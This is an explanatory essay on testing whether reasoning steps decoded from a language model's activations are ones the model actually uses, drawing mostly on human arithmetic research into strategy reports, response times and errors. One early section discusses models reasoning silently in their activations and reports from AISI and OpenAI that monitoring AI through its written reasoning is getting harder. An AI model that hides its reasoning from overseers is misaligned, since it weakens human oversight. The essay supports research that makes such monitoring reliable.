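# Testing whether decoded reasoning steps are the ones a language model uses

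## What a decoded reasoning step is, and what it leaves unproved

A decoded reasoning step is a value or concept that researchers read from a language model's internal activity while the model works towards an answer. For example, a person working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 on paper would probably write 21, then 42, then 49, but a language model can print 49 without writing any intermediate steps. Suppose a researcher applies a decoder, meaning any method that turns a model's internal numbers into readable content, and the decoder shows "21". This reading is evidence about what the model's internal activity contains, or about the decoder. The model may have added 4 and 17 and used the result to get 49, but that is a claim about cause, which the reading alone does not prove.

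This example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave the sum to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model answered 49. Their decoder, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an internal state generally makes the model more likely to say. It showed 21 and 42, though the model wrote neither. Values like these, worked out on the way from a question to its answer, are called intermediate steps.

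### From prompt to answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words, numbers, punctuation marks. The prompt in the Opus experiment, "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", comes to roughly a dozen of them. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes the tokens in a fixed series of stages, or layers. At each token's position the model keeps a vector, which is just a long list of numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

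new vector = old vector + what the layer adds

Each layer's attention mechanism also uses the vectors at earlier positions. Without it, the vector at the equals sign could not contain any information about 4 or 17.

Until the first layers have processed it, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The numbers computed during the pass, including the residual stream, are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

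There is good reason to expect 21 somewhere in the activations. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the residual stream is a bottleneck between layers. If one layer works out 21 and a later layer doubles it, the residual stream vector has to carry the 21 in some form. According to the review, that form is probably a direction in the space of possible vectors. The argument seems sound, but it applies only if the model solves the sum in those steps, which is the point in dispute.

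### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so a model can carry out only so many steps in a row before it must produce a token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that models usually get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes input for the next pass. This is written reasoning, or "chain of thought". If a model prints "4 + 17 = 21" before it prints 49, anyone can read the intermediate result, though the text is still not a complete record of the model's computation. In latent reasoning, the model carries out several steps in its activations without writing any of them down.

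In 2026 the balance between written and internal reasoning began to shift. In September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model improved its performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, an anonymous source had identified the technique as recurrent depth, in which the model sends its activations through the same layers more than once before it outputs a token, so more steps fit into a single pass. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the recurrence but replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If that figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, but the figure is OpenAI's own, and the company gave Hashim no further detail.

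The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reported direct measurements in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let overseers keep track of AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to its technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that take those students up to about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

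Recurrent depth may not be the main reason models get better at reasoning without written steps. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that some changes of architecture improve this ability, but so does lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better prediction of text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Every developer wants better prediction, so models would probably do more of their reasoning silently even if nobody set out to make them do so. OpenAI treats this ability as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, and still expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. Overseers can look at activations instead, but they then need to know whether the steps they read there are the ones the model used.

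### Four explanations of the same reading

The obvious explanation for why the decoder shows 21 is that the model computed 21 and used it. On this account, some layer adds 4 and 17 and writes the result into the residual stream, and later layers double it and add 7. This would make 21 a cause of the answer, so if the stream had held 22 at that point, the model would have printed 51 instead of 49.

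But the model could reach 49 in other ways. It could double the two numbers separately and compute 8 + 34 + 7, which produces 42 along the way but not 21. It could also have memorized the answer to this exact problem during training, a shortcut that skips the intermediate steps. In either case, the model might still add 4 and 17, perhaps because training has made it add small numbers whenever a plus sign stands between them. The 21 would then be a by-product, present in the activations and correctly decoded but not used to produce the 49.

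A decoded representation can be a by-product that the model does not use for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with different tasks to do on them, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. They then replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked to name the language, the model now said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have used some information about the language to do this, as Gurnee and colleagues note, but it did not use the copy that the lens displays. The same could be true of a decoded 21, so showing that the model does not use one readable copy would not show that it never computed the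 number.

A correlation can also produce the reading. Suppose that the decoder is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from activations, and suppose that they train it on many sums of the form (*a* + *b*) × 2 + 7. Call the intermediate value *x* and the answer *y*. Then

*y* = 2*x* + 7, and therefore *x* = (*y* − 7) / 2.

Because every answer goes with exactly one intermediate value, a probe that finds only 49 in the activations can learn to output 21 and be right every time. It can just as easily get 21 from the operands, since 4 and 17 are in the prompt and always go with 21. In both cases the probe detects real information in the activations, but that information is the answer or the operands, not a separate representation of 21.

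The last possibility is a decoder artefact, a step that owes its appearance to the reading method. If the activations encode the sizes of 4 and 17 along two different directions, a probe that gives both directions equal weight outputs their total. The probe has then done the addition, and the model may never have done it at all. A decoder that is itself a language model, trained to describe activations in sentences, has still more room to fill in a step that the model under study skipped. Searching can create artefacts too. Someone who looks through 25 layers at a dozen token positions has 300 ranked lists of words in which to find a 21, and may find one far down a list by luck. (Luck is a much worse explanation of a 21 at the very top.)

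Correlation and artefact overlap, because a probe that turns 49 into 21 is also doing a little arithmetic. The distinction still helps a researcher find the fault. If the question or the answer reveals the step, the researcher needs a better set of problems, such as a set that varies the multiplier and the final addend so that the same answer goes with many intermediate values. If the decoder can work out the step unaided, the researcher can use a weaker decoder, or check what the same decoder finds where the model cannot have done the calculation.

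Accuracy does not help much in choosing among the four, because under every one of them the model prints 49 and the decoder shows 21. Testing more problems helps a little, since a model that gets a thousand unfamiliar sums right is not guessing and almost certainly has not memorised them all. But a model could also get every sum right by doubling the numbers separately, without ever using *a* + *b*. The decoder's accuracy does not settle the question either, because the probe that works backwards from the answer is always right too. AISI's 40-minute problems also measure accuracy, so they show that the model does a great deal of work internally but not which steps it uses.

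### Converging operations

Psychologists faced this kind of problem long before language models existed. In *Operationism and the Concept of Perception* (1956), Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen named the remedy "converging operations", which they defined as two or more experimental procedures that together let a researcher select or eliminate rival hypotheses that could explain a result. The procedures have to differ enough that their outcomes could disagree. Repeating one experiment with more participants makes its result more certain, but it doesn't rule out any of the explanations that fit it.

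Research on taboo words gives a simple case. *A test of the perceptual defense hypothesis* (Walters, Banks and Ryder, 1959) found that people had higher visual recognition thresholds for taboo words than for ordinary ones, meaning roughly that they needed a better look to identify them. Walters and colleagues took this as support for "perceptual defense", the idea that the mind keeps disturbing material from being properly seen. But the viewers may have seen the taboo words perfectly well and been reluctant to say them to an experimenter. Measuring more thresholds in the same way cannot separate these two explanations. A better test is to show viewers a string of letters and have them press one button if it is a word and another if it is not, so that they never have to say it. If they still do worse on taboo words, reluctance to say them is no longer a good explanation.

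This sort of response bias may not be the only rival explanation, though. Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, reviewed the experiments of the time mainly for how well they ruled it out. He concluded that all of them still needed a further operation to exclude another explanation, which he called the stimulus-effect hypothesis. Converging operations eliminate only the rivals that someone has thought of and designed a test against, so they can't guarantee that none remain.

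Agreement between measurements also means little unless a definite hypothesis connects them. The psychologist Christopher Green argues in *Operationism again* that a concept must be something apart from the procedures that measure it. Without such a concept, he writes, two agreeing measurements mean no more than a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. Similarly, two decoders that both show 21 may share a flaw, for instance if researchers trained both on problems where the step can be inferred from the answer. The hypothesis must therefore be about the model, such as "the later layers double this 21", and researchers must test it in ways that could show it to be false.

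### The parallel with people's reports, and its limit

The nearest human counterpart to a decoded step is a strategy report, a person's statement of how they solved a problem. Someone who has just done the sum may say "I added 4 and 17 first, and got 21." The statement may be accurate, but the person may instead have noticed the 21 and reached the answer some other way, reconstructed a sensible method afterwards from the question and the answer, or described steps only because the experimenter asked for them. Arithmetic researchers therefore compared such reports with response times and errors, which do not depend on what people say.

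A decoded step is only partly like a person's report. A person's report can be wrong because of forgetting, embarrassment or a wish to please. When the lens showed 21, nobody had asked the model anything, and the model had stated nothing. The reading came from an outside instrument, so the concerns are what the instrument was trained on, which words it can display, and how much it can compute for itself. The Jacobian lens is a little closer to a report than a probe is, because it looks for things the model is disposed to say, but a disposition to say "21" is not a statement that 21 was a step. In this respect a silent model is more like an infant than like an adult in an arithmetic experiment. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, recommend converging operations for research on infants' perception because infants cannot tell anyone what they see.

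Asking people how they solve a sum may change how they solve the next one, but a researcher can record a model's activations during a forward pass and decode them afterwards, with any number of instruments, without changing the pass. Researchers can test a claim about the steps the same way in both cases. If a person or a model uses 21 as a step towards 49, then 21 has to come first, a mistake in it should carry through to the answer, and interfering with it should change that answer.

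## How arithmetic research checked strategy reports against response times

Researchers can use response times to test a child's report of how she solved a sum, because different strategies take different amounts of time. If she says she solved 3 + 5 by counting "6, 7, 8", she has described three steps. She should take slightly longer on 4 + 5, which needs a fourth step. If she says she remembered the answer, her report doesn't imply that 4 + 5 should take one count longer. Researchers can work out both predictions without assuming that the report is true, provided that the total time is the sum of the times for each step.

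*Timing the Brain* describes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's study of how people decide whether a digit is above or below five. He divided the task into identifying the digit, comparing it with five, selecting a response and checking for errors. Spelling the digit out as a word changed the time for identification, using a digit close to five changed the time for comparison, and switching hands changed the time for selecting a response. Each change added its own amount to the total response time, regardless of the other changes.

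### Counting on from the larger number

The best-known timing prediction for addition comes from Guy Groen and John Parkman. In 1972 they proposed that first graders start from the larger addend (the addends are the two numbers in the sum) and count up by ones. For a sum *m* + *n*, this gives

RT = *a* + *b* × min(*m*, *n*)

where RT is the response time, min(*m*, *n*) is the smaller addend, *b* is the time for one count, and *a* is the time for everything else, such as reading the problem and giving the answer. Psychologists call this the min model. For 3 + 5 the child starts at 5 and counts three times, so RT = *a* + 3*b*. For 2 + 9 she starts at 9 and counts twice, so RT = *a* + 2*b*. She should be faster on 2 + 9, even though its total is larger.

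Other ways of counting reverse that order. A child who counts from one to the total needs 8 counts for 3 + 5 and 11 for 2 + 9. A child who always counts on from the first number needs 5 and 9. Among counting methods, then, only counting on from the larger addend predicts a faster response to 2 + 9 than to 3 + 5.

Groen and Parkman gave addition problems with totals up to 9 to first graders, who answered by pressing buttons labelled 0 to 9. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* that the smaller addend best predicted response times, with each extra unit adding 410 milliseconds. At that rate, counting would take 1,230 ms for 3 + 5 and 820 ms for 2 + 9. Children solved ties such as 3 + 3 faster, and larger ties did not seem to take longer, so Groen and Parkman suggested that children remember those answers.

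Response times like these are of little use if children are still getting used to the buttons. *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts* describes an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which first graders worked through the problems on three separate days and saw the correct answer after each problem. The analysis concentrated on the third day, when the children knew the routine and the experimenters had asked them to be quick.

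Groen and Parkman found a much smaller slope for adults, only 20 ms per unit. If adults were counting, they would get through 50 numbers a second, which the two researchers judged implausible. They proposed instead that adults remember the answers to small sums and count only when memory fails, on roughly 5% of trials. If counting takes about 400 ms per step, the average slope would then be 0.05 × 400 = 20 ms, which matches the observed slope. On this account, the min model fits adults' average times even though adults rarely count.

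### Why larger sums take longer

People solve arithmetic problems more slowly and make more errors as the numbers get bigger. This is called the problem-size effect, and it is easy to find. In *Mental Arithmetic Processes*, Frampton and Faulkenberry had 23 students judge whether addition equations were true or false. The students took 1,453 ms on average for small problems and 1,819 ms for large ones.

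Counting explains the problem-size effect directly, since larger addends generally need more counts. But recalling answers from memory can also produce it. School textbooks contain fewer problems with large numbers, so people practise those less and may recall the answers more slowly. Children also make more mistakes when they count out large sums, and Robert Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed in 1984 that these wrong answers stay in memory and compete with the right one. Interference between similar facts may also contribute. Jane Zbrodoff tested this in 1995 with sums made of letters and numbers, such as A + 3, which let her control how much people practised each problem and how much the problems overlapped. The effect appeared when she combined unequal practice with overlap, and it came from recall, not counting.

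So the rise in response times alone can't be used to distinguish counting from retrieval. Its shape might help, because a counting model predicts a straight line. In work from 1978 onwards, Mark Ashcraft and colleagues found that, with ties excluded, the square of the total best predicted adults' response times. A squared term means a curve that gets steeper, and Ashcraft took this as evidence that people search a mental table of addition facts, with longer searches for larger numbers. But the first of these experiments had 12 participants, and the total and its square correlated at .966, which made them almost interchangeable as predictors. In a later experiment with 20 participants, response times correlated at .777 with the smaller addend, .737 with the total and .775 with the squared total, and these differences are too small to decide between theories.

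Barrouillet and Thevenot therefore analysed a larger data set, in which 91 adults solved each of the 16 sums with addends from 1 to 4 six times. Average times rose steadily with both addends, from 590 ms for 1 + 1 to 768 ms for 2 + 4, although almost everyone had assumed that adults remember the answers to these sums. Ties were again faster than the rest. They concluded that adults may run a very fast, automatic procedure, like moving along a mental number line. Defenders of retrieval have replied that a model of interference in memory also predicts the times on such small sums closely, so there are still two explanations for the same pattern after more than forty years of increasingly careful timing.

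### What averaging over strategies hides

In 1988, Siegler wrote that "the min model is wrong," which was the conclusion of his 1987 paper, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*. The model had seemed to settle the question for children by the 1980s because it fitted the response times of both groups and individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education.

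In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) timed children from kindergarten to second grade on simple additions, as in the usual experiment, but also asked them how they had solved the problems. Averaged over all trials, their times rose linearly with the smaller addend, as in earlier studies. From these averages alone, he would have concluded, as other researchers had, that first and second graders count on from the larger number.

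The children's reports did not fit that conclusion. They reported counting on from the larger addend on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, including counting from one, remembering the answer and breaking the problem into easier ones. By their own account, most children switched among at least three of the five.

Either the reports were unreliable or the averages were misleading. To find out which, Siegler sorted the response times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. On trials where children said they had counted on from the larger addend, the min model accounted for 86% of the variance in response times (roughly, how much the times differ from one another), more than in the unsorted data or in any past study. On trials where they reported anything else, it always accounted for less than 40%, and other predictors did better.

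A hypothetical example shows how the averages could have been so misleading. Suppose some children remember the answer on seven of ten trials, which always takes 1 second. On the other three, they count on from the larger addend, which takes 1 second plus 1 second per count.

| Smaller addend | Remembered (7 trials) | Counted on (3 trials) | Average of all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.3 s |
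| 2 | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 1.6 s |
| 3 | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 | 1.0 s | 5.0 s | 2.2 s |

The averages in the last column rise by exactly 0.3 seconds per unit, even though these children usually remember the answer and take a full second per count when they do count. Remembering adds the same amount to every row, so all of the variation down the column comes from the minority of trials on which they count. A researcher who had only that column would find that the min model fits perfectly and would wrongly conclude that the children always count on, at 0.3 seconds a count.

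In the 40 single trials, unlike in the averages, the smaller addend accounts for only about 7% of the variance in response times. Whether the child remembered or counted accounts for about 78%, and the two together account for all of it. Averaging removes the variation that would have shown that the times came from a mix of remembering and counting.

Children's choice of strategy depends on the problem. In Siegler's data, they counted up from the larger number most often when the other number was very small, as in 9 + 1, where counting from one takes ten times as many counts. On 5 + 5, counting from one takes only twice as many, and children used it more often because young children find it easier than starting from an arbitrary number. The smaller addend therefore predicts both how long a strategy takes and which strategy a child picks, and an average response time combines the two effects.

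The timing results support the reports as a set, because sorting the times by reported strategy would not have separated them so clearly if most of the reports had been wrong. Individual reports can still be false. In a later experiment that Siegler ran with Eric Jenkins, some four- and five-year-olds said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

### Adults' reports and the slow tail

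In 1996, Jo-Anne LeFevre, Greg Sadesky and Jeffrey Bisanz applied the same approach to 16 adults, who solved each of the 100 sums with addends from 0 to 9 and reported how they had done it. According to Barrouillet and Thevenot, the adults reported remembering the answer on more than 80% of small sums, but on only 47% of sums above 10, excluding ties such as 6 + 6. On the rest of those larger sums, they used a slower procedure, such as counting or turning the problem into an easier one.

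This changed the explanation of the problem-size effect. On trials where adults said they had remembered the answer, response times still rose with problem size, but much less than across all trials and not very regularly. Most of the effect therefore came from people switching to slower methods on larger problems, which average times don't show. Each adult solved each sum only once, so there were few responses on the remembered trials, and the irregular rise in their times may just be noise.

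Jamie Campbell and Marcie Penner-Wilger looked for the mixture of strategies in the response times themselves, in *Calculation Latency: The μ of Memory and the τ of Transformation* (2006). Response times usually bunch around a typical value and then trail off in a long tail of slow responses. A common way to describe this shape, the ex-Gaussian distribution, treats each time as the sum of a part that varies symmetrically around a centre, μ, and a part that is usually short but occasionally long, with average τ. The mean response time is then

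mean RT = μ + τ.

A mean of 1,300 ms could come from μ = 1,100 and τ = 200, or from μ = 800 and τ = 500. In the first case people are a bit slow on every trial, and in the second they are usually quick but sometimes very slow. Campbell and Penner-Wilger linked μ, the centre, to memory and τ, the tail, to transformation, meaning procedures such as solving 7 + 8 as 8 + 2 + 5. The invented children in the table above illustrate why this makes sense. Their median time is 1.0 second in every row, and only their slow trials get slower as the smaller addend grows.

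This analysis does not rely on strategy reports, so it can provide independent evidence for or against them. But lapses of attention and unusually slow recall also produce response times in the tail, so a large τ does not prove that anyone calculated. Reports and response-time distributions are a good pair of converging operations because they have different faults.

### When a report adds something

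People can often guess a plausible strategy from the problem alone. Someone who has just solved 27 + 36 may say "I did it in several steps" because the numbers are large, without remembering any steps. Such a report adds no information beyond the problem itself, just as a probe that calculates 21 from the operands doesn't show whether the model computed it. The report therefore can't predict response times better than the size of the numbers does. A report gains support when it predicts response times, trial by trial, better than features of the problem do.

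Tschentscher and Hauk (2015) compared strategy reports directly with response times in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic*. Adults solved additions and multiplications and pressed a button as soon as they knew the answer. Two possible answers then appeared for only 750 ms, which discouraged people from pressing before they had finished. After each problem, they reported whether they had known the answer or worked it out in one, two, three or more steps.

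Across the 19 people in the analysis, these ratings predicted response times as well as or better than the sum or product of the numbers did, depending on the operation. One reason is that people use tricks. For example, someone who solves 9 × 6 as 60 − 6 may answer it faster than 8 × 6, even though the numbers are larger. A report can show who used the trick, which can't be inferred from the size of the numbers.

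The result is a little weaker than it looks. Tschentscher and Hauk left out two further participants who never reported remembering an answer and mostly chose a single option on the scale. Those two had response times much like everyone else's, so leaving them out removed people whose reports and times did not match. The rule above also doesn't exclude the possibility that people might notice a problem took them a long time and infer that they must have used several steps. Their reports would then predict their response times only because they were based on those times.

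Siegler's result is harder to explain by supposing that children simply call their slow trials "counting". That would produce a set of slow trials, but there is no obvious reason why the times in that set would follow the smaller addend so closely, or why times in the other sets would follow it so much less closely. Strategy reports are therefore more convincing when they predict a pattern within the trials they label than when they only separate slow trials from fast ones.

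Response times can also fail to support strategy reports. Frampton and Faulkenberry showed students the same equations in digits ("5 + 7 = 12") and in words ("five + seven = twelve"). The students reported a shift from recognising the answer towards calculating it on large problems in words. If they did calculate more often there, the gap in response time between large and small problems should have been wider for words than for digits. It was practically the same, so the response times did not support the reported shift. The earlier Canadian experiment they were repeating had found both the shift in reports and the wider gap, so the mismatch may be due to their task or sample and not to reports in general. Their students also only had to accept or reject an answer already on the screen, which people can sometimes do without solving the sum.

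When strategy reports are accurate, researchers can use them to answer questions that response times alone can't settle. People with weaker arithmetic skills show a larger problem-size effect, perhaps because they remember fewer answers or calculate more slowly. In *Efficiency of arithmetic procedures modulates the problem-size effect in subtraction*, Núñez-Peña, Colomé and Tubau sorted the trials of more and less skilled adults by reported strategy. The two groups reported the same strategies for each size of problem and were equally fast when they remembered the answer. The skilled group did better only when people calculated. Total response times could not have distinguished the two explanations, since both predict that less skilled people are slower on large problems.

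### Whether the second operation waits for the first

Unlike a single addition, a problem like (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has several steps whose order people can report, such as adding first and doubling afterwards. A response time gives only the total for all the steps, so researchers have to measure what happens during the trial to check that order.

In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) asked adults to point to the results of single-digit additions and subtractions on a number line and recorded the path of the finger. The finger first headed towards the larger number in the problem, then slowly veered towards the result, with a deviation that unfolded in proportion to the smaller number. Counting on would produce this order, but sliding along a mental number line without counting probably would too, and pointing at a number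 line may encourage people to slide.

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, studied how the mind passes results from one operation to the next. They asked people to add two to a digit or subtract two from it, and then decide whether the result was larger or smaller than five. In the simple view, which they trace to Alan Turing, the mind works in series, finishing the first operation before passing its result to the second.

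Certain digits can test whether people finish adding before they start comparing. Suppose the task is to add two to a digit and judge whether the result is larger than five. The digit 6 becomes 8, and both are larger than five. But 4 becomes 6, so the digit on the screen is smaller than five while the right answer is "larger". If people compare only after adding, the 4 should cause no conflict. If they start comparing earlier, the 4 favours the wrong response, which should make them slower or less accurate. Researchers call this interference, and it can reveal an overlap between the two steps that people might never mention in a report.

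Sackur and Dehaene ran four experiments, each with a different method. In one, they analysed ordinary response times. In another, they used the cued-response method, in which a signal forces people to answer at a set moment. If the signal comes early, people must answer before they finish the computation. A third experiment used priming, which measures how a number shown beforehand affects the response to the next one. In the last, people had to choose an answer to digits they could not consciously see.

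People did the arithmetic and the comparison roughly in sequence, but they started comparing before they had finished the arithmetic, at first using the digit on the screen instead of the result. A person who says "I added two, then I compared" is therefore mostly right about the order, but leaves out an early comparison that she could hardly have noticed. An early sign of the second operation does not mean that the person skipped the first. The same caution applies to language models, where layer depth takes the place of time.

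The experiment with unseen digits tested single operations as well as a chain of two. A 2, 4, 6 or 8 appeared just below the threshold of visibility, and people had to name it, do arithmetic on it, compare it, or do arithmetic and then compare the result (Dehaene, 2006, lecture slides, *The human Turing machine*). Sackur and Dehaene found that people could do each operation without being aware of the digit, but could not chain the arithmetic and the comparison. So a person's ability to do each step is not evidence that she did them one after the other.

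Passing a result from one step to the next also takes time. Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared pairs of speeded tasks in which the second needed the result of the first with pairs in which the two were independent. Chaining made responses more variable and slowed them beyond the usual delay from doing two tasks in a row. If someone claims to have used an intermediate result, this extra delay is one thing to look for, because a person who worked out the two parts separately would not show it.

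People can also retain an intermediate result after finishing a calculation. In *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations*, people added three numbers and afterwards found it hard to tell the sum of the first two from the numbers in the problem. After 3 + 4 + 6, for example, they might have trouble rejecting 7. This is the closest human parallel to a decoded 21, since it detects an intermediate value without asking people to report their steps. It is good evidence that people computed the 7, but they could have done so and still reached 13 by adding 4 and 6 first. An error in the sum of the first two numbers that carried through to the total would be better evidence of whether they used that sum.

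## Errors, instructions and disputed reports in human arithmetic

Researchers can also check a strategy report against a person's wrong answers, because different methods tend to produce different errors. A child who solves 3 + 5 by counting on from 5 may stop one count too early or too late, so her wrong answers will tend to be 7 or 9 and are very unlikely to be 15. Someone who tries to remember the answer might well say 15, because they may recall 3 × 5 = 15 instead.

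A typical memory error in multiplication is 7 × 8 = 48. The right answer is 56, and 48 is the answer to 6 × 8, so the person probably recalled a neighboring fact. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, reports how often such errors occurred in an experiment she ran with Jamie Campbell. In it, 74 students said the answers to additions and multiplications of numbers from 2 to 9, which they either heard or saw as digits. On the multiplications shown as digits, the students made 417 errors, and 348 of these (83%) were products of other single-digit numbers. Only 36 of the numbers from 1 to 81 are such products, so random guesses in that range would match one less than half the time.

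The additions produced an even clearer sign of memory at work. Of the 99 errors on small sums in digits, 34 were the product of the two numbers. On larger sums this happened once in 159 errors. If the students had just misread the plus sign, they should have multiplied the larger numbers too, so interference from memorised products seems the better explanation. (They may also have found it easier to catch themselves before saying that 7 + 8 is 56.)

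Some errors have more to do with reading the problem than with solving it. About a third of the wrong products contained a digit from the problem, as in 9 × 6 = 36. The digit usually kept its place, so a digit on the right of the problem appeared on the right of the answer.

A single error rarely shows which method a person used. If someone says that 3 + 5 is 9, they may have counted one too many or recalled the answer to 4 + 5. Neighbouring addition problems always have answers one apart, so the two kinds of mistake look the same. They are easier to distinguish in multiplication. Recalling the answer to a neighbour of 7 × 8 gives 48, 49, 63 or 64, while a slip in adding up eights would more likely give something like 55 or 57, which are not in the times tables up to 10 × 10. But a person who loses track of how many eights she has added may also say 48. Researchers therefore need to look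 at the pattern over many errors and compare it with people's reports and response times.

In *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, Jolles (2015) studied 106 Dutch children who solved simple multiplications and then described how they had done it. Jolles tested whether their reports predicted response times, accuracy, errors and choice of strategy in the ways earlier research would suggest. The analysis controlled for differences between problems and for each child's mathematical ability, verbal ability and speed at decoding words. Without these controls, the reports could have looked accurate merely because children who are good at maths answer faster and also say "I remembered" more often.

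The reports were largely consistent with the expected patterns. This supports the reports better than a match with response times alone would, since a child who labels her slow answers "counting" would not automatically make the mistakes that counting produces. But some of the earlier research behind the expected patterns probably relied on strategy reports too, so the test is not fully independent of such reports.

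### Whether the report is true, and whether asking changes the method

Psychologists distinguish two ways in which a report can mislead. It can lack veridicality, meaning that the person did not do what she describes, or it can show reactivity, meaning that having to report changed how she solved the problem. An accurate report can still be reactive. Someone who knows she will have to explain herself may count carefully on a sum she would otherwise have answered from memory, and then truthfully say that she counted.

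Robinson's 2001 study of children's subtraction compared three conditions that help to separate whether reporting changes how children work from whether their reports are true. In one, the children gave no reports; in another, they described their solution after each problem (a retrospective report); and in the third, they talked while they worked (a concurrent report). If children who report are slower or more accurate than children who don't, reporting has probably changed how they work. The silent condition can't show whether the reports are true, because it contains no reports to check, so researchers have to test whether the reports predict times or errors. The timing of the report also matters, because a child who describes her method afterwards may forget it or tidy it up, but talking during the calculation takes up attention she needs for the problem.

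Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) looked for both problems in adults. LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz had found that adults often report working out simple sums instead of remembering them, but Kirk and Ashcraft thought the instructions in that study might have revealed what the researchers hoped to find. They therefore varied the instructions. One group received much the same ones as before. Two others received biased versions, one suggesting that people normally remember such answers and the other that they normally work them out. A silent control group solved the problems without reporting anything.

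Both the reports and the response times shifted with the instructions. If only the reports had shifted, the simplest explanation would have been that people solved the sums as usual and then said what the experimenter seemed to want. The change in response times suggests that at least some of them also changed their method. The silent group is needed as a baseline because comparing the two biased groups only with each other wouldn't show which was behaving abnormally.

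Kirk and Ashcraft also raised a doubt that changing the instructions cannot remove. Remembering a number fact is automatic, so a person may be unaware of the process and have nothing to describe. "I remembered" could then mean only "I didn't notice myself doing anything". Kirk and Ashcraft warned that "great care must be taken" in collecting reports, but did not reject them altogether.

Having to report their methods affects some people more than others. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, had 64 adults solve single-digit multiplications, sometimes with instructions to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. Half of them also reported their methods. People with low arithmetic fluency became slower and more accurate when they had to report, while people with average or high fluency performed as before. The less fluent group also responded more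 strongly than the others to the speed and accuracy instructions, but only when they were reporting. This is a problem for the method because less fluent people probably use the widest mix of strategies, so theirs are the reports researchers most want. The unchanged times in the fluent group suggest that reporting did not alter their methods, but they are not conclusive, since fluent people may be able to switch between remembering and a quick calculation without any visible change in speed.

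Familiarity can also affect what people report, and may help explain why they report more calculation on sums in words. In one of Metcalfe's experiments, 60 students practised some sums in words and then solved new sums made from the same numbers. They reported remembering the answer about 5 percentage points more often than on new sums with unpractised numbers. In a second experiment, the students practised only judging which of two number words was larger, and the difference on the later sums was about 9 points. They had not practised addition, so the familiar words may only have made them feel that they knew the answer. However, students with a larger rise in reported remembering also tended to gain more speed in the first experiment and more accuracy in the second. This suggests that many of them had changed their strategy and not just their description of it.

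### A test that does not ask for a report

*Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic?* (Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol, 2007) proposed a way to detect calculation without asking people how they solved a problem. A person who works out 37 + 28 will probably add 30 and 20, hold the 50 in mind, add 7 and 8, and combine the results. Her attention moves from 37 and 28 to their parts, so her memory of the original numbers should fade. Someone who recalls the answer doesn't take the numbers apart, and should still recognise them easily.

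In the experiment, the word "Addition" might appear, followed by 9, then 4, then 13. The participant pressed a key to say whether 13 was the right sum. On a third of the trials another number followed, perhaps a 5, and she had to say whether it was one of the first two. This happened too rarely to make it worth memorising the numbers on purpose. On other trials she only had to judge whether the third number lay between the first two, which requires no calculation. If people take longer to recognise the numbers after adding them than after comparing them, the extra time is the sign that they calculated.

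These are the average recognition times from the first experiment:

| Numbers in the problem | After adding | After comparing | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit, total up to 10 | 1,180 ms | 1,127 ms | 53 ms |
| One digit, total above 10 | 1,358 ms | 1,157 ms | 201 ms |
| Two digits | 1,562 ms | 1,185 ms | 377 ms |

The difference in the first row was small enough to be due to chance, so Thevenot and colleagues concluded that adults remember the smallest sums and calculate at least some of the others. In a second experiment, they compared people with high and low scores on an arithmetic test. For one-digit sums above 10, the low scorers took 195 ms longer to recognise the numbers after adding, while the high scorers took no longer. The high scorers therefore seem to remember these answers rather than just calculate them faster.

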